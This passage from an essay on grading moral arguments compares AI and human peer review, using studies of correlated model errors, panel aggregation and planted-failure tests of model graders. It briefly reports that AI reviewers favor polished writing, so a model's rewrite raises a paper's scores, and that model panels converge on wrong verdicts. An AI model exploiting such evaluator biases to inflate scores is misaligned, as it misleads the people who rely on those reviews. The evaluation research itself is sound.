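Some researchers would abandon the human standard altogether. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, studied 134 reviews that well-paid academics had written of 124 draft papers. Of the draft authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same drafts. Its reviews beat the human reviews by wide margins on every criterion, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate.

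GPT-5.5 did most of the judging, and a model may give higher ratings to text written the way models write. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the model's style, and they also had former journal editors compare a sample of the reviews without knowing who wrote them. The editors preferred the model's reviews too, which is good evidence that those reviews were better by editors' standards. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the model's advice ended up with better papers.

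Human judgments of papers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted were not accepted by the other. Choosing at random would have given around three-quarters, since the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions. The committees were closer to chance than to the full agreement that a standard would ideally provide.

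The opposing view is that detection is too narrow a skill to settle who should set the standard. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a review system with a high error-detection rate concentrated on whether a paper's claims were valid, while human reviewers put more emphasis on clarity and novelty. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division. People wrote 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as that it lacked novelty, while AI systems wrote 62% of those about particular claims. In ethics, a grader could catch every planted flaw without being able to comment on an essay as a whole, as a tutor might by writing that an essay on abortion is careful and valid but never engages with what the two sides actually disagree about.

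This view is right about what the test measures, but it doesn't show that people are good at judging the rest. They comment more on novelty, but that doesn't mean they judge it well, and the NeurIPS committees give some reason to doubt their judgment. Informed people also weigh ethical considerations differently from one another, so a model that disagrees with the average tutor about their weight hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

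To find out how much of a disagreement comes from missed flaws, a tester can show people the flaw they overlooked and ask them to grade the argument again. If the tutors lower their mark for Dana's argument from 75 to about 50, their own considered judgment supports the model, and the revised marks are a better standard than the original ones. If they keep the mark at 75 because they think the flaw hardly matters, the disagreement is about how much weight the flaw deserves, and no detection rate can resolve it. The tester should also show the tutors some spurious flaws, to check that they aren't accepting whatever they are told.

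*Position: Peer Review Demands AI–Human Mutual Supervision* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third arrangement, in which people and AI have separate roles and supervise one another. For moral essays, a model could check each step of the argument, and a person could decide how much the faults matter and what the essay has left out. The person could revise a hasty mark in light of the model's objections and overrule any that miss the point. This division seems sensible on present evidence, though nobody has tested it on moral arguments.

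### What a panel can add

If one grader misses too many flaws, the obvious solution is to use several. The most relevant large study is *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), by Wei, Mueller and colleagues. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews.

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as human reviewers' scores agreed with each other. But the combined scores of all eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. All eight reviews together still omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named.

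According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together when they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. In another part of the study, nine models acted as the final decision-maker. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

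The study measures agreement with human reviewers. Some of the weaknesses the models missed may have been matters of taste or reviewers' mistakes, and the main measure gave the models no credit for faults that only they had noticed. A second group of people would also have missed some of what the first group named. The 33% to 47% figure is therefore not a miss rate for real flaws. The correlated errors are more worrying, because they limit what a panel of models can do even if each model is as good as a person.

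Litvak's results look like the opposite. The best single system caught 71 planted errors, but all the systems together caught 93. This is probably partly because planted errors are definite mistakes, while human reviewers also complain about things like novelty, which models mention less. The rest may be because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it. The 11 systems he lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, so an editor would have to read about 360 comments per paper, many of them duplicates, to benefit from the full pool.

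Shared blind spots limit how much adding models helps. Suppose each of eight models misses 30% of the flaws. If their misses were unrelated, fewer than one flaw in 10,000 would get past all eight. Now suppose that a third of each model's misses, or 10% of all the flaws, are of a kind that no model can detect, and that the rest are unrelated. About 14% of the flaws would then get past two models, 11% past three, and 10% past all eight, so adding models after the third would barely help.

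Better models may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, and that having a model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores. If every grader on a panel favors the same kind of polished writing, adding more graders who share that bias won't correct for it.

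The panel's error rates also depend on its rule for combining verdicts. If eight graders each wrongly flag 10% of clean arguments, independently of one another, at least one will flag 57% of the clean arguments. Requiring all eight to agree before flagging an argument would nearly eliminate false alarms but let through any flaw that even one grader missed. Planted flaws help the tester choose between such rules, because the tester can see which flaws every grader missed. To catch those, the panel needs a different kind of grader, perhaps a person.

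### Planted cases in daily use

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, has used planted failures to maintain the graders that check its tools' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a false factual claim, flattery or a weak argument. A flag sends the output to a human analyst. The analysts received more flags than they could handle, and nearly all of them were wrong. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures, it did not confirm 94% of them.

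The team made three changes. They chose the best model for each grader, and they softened the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. For most graders, they also ran the model several times, up to five, and raised a flag only if every run agreed.

Changes like these could easily have made the graders miss real failures. To guard against that, the team wrote 570 cases with severe, unmistakable failures, and people checked each one. The team compared each new setting on these cases and on 2,482 ordinary test cases, also synthetic. It accepted a new setting only if the graders for the most critical failures, such as harmful advice to students, caught every severe case.

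| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Severe planted failures caught, by grader | 73% to 100% | 100% for every grader |
| Flags on the ordinary cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (49%) |

False flags fell 99%, from 3,978 to 45. The comparison is a little uneven, because people checked all of the later flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the earlier ones. The team also chose the settings using the same cases that produced these results, so the graders may do worse on new material. Some graders had as few as 12 severe cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

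The grader for weak or unsupported arguments is the closest to a grader of moral essays. Its detection rate on severe cases was 100% both before and after the changes, but its flags on ordinary cases fell from about 379 to one. Most of the lost flags were presumably false, but a set of severe cases can't show whether the grader now misses moderate ones. Requiring every run to agree makes such misses more likely. If a single run catches a subtle flaw 60% of the time, and the runs are independent, all five will catch it only 8% of the time. Runs of one model are not independent, so the real loss would be smaller.

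Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that their severe cases don't measure performance on borderline ones, and using severe cases was probably reasonable for their purpose. It would be a bad choice for moral arguments. Under the new rubric for weak arguments, a response passes unless the weakness dominates it, but an equivocation on a single word can ruin an argument. If Dana's essay were careful in every sentence except the one that equivocates, this grader would probably pass it.
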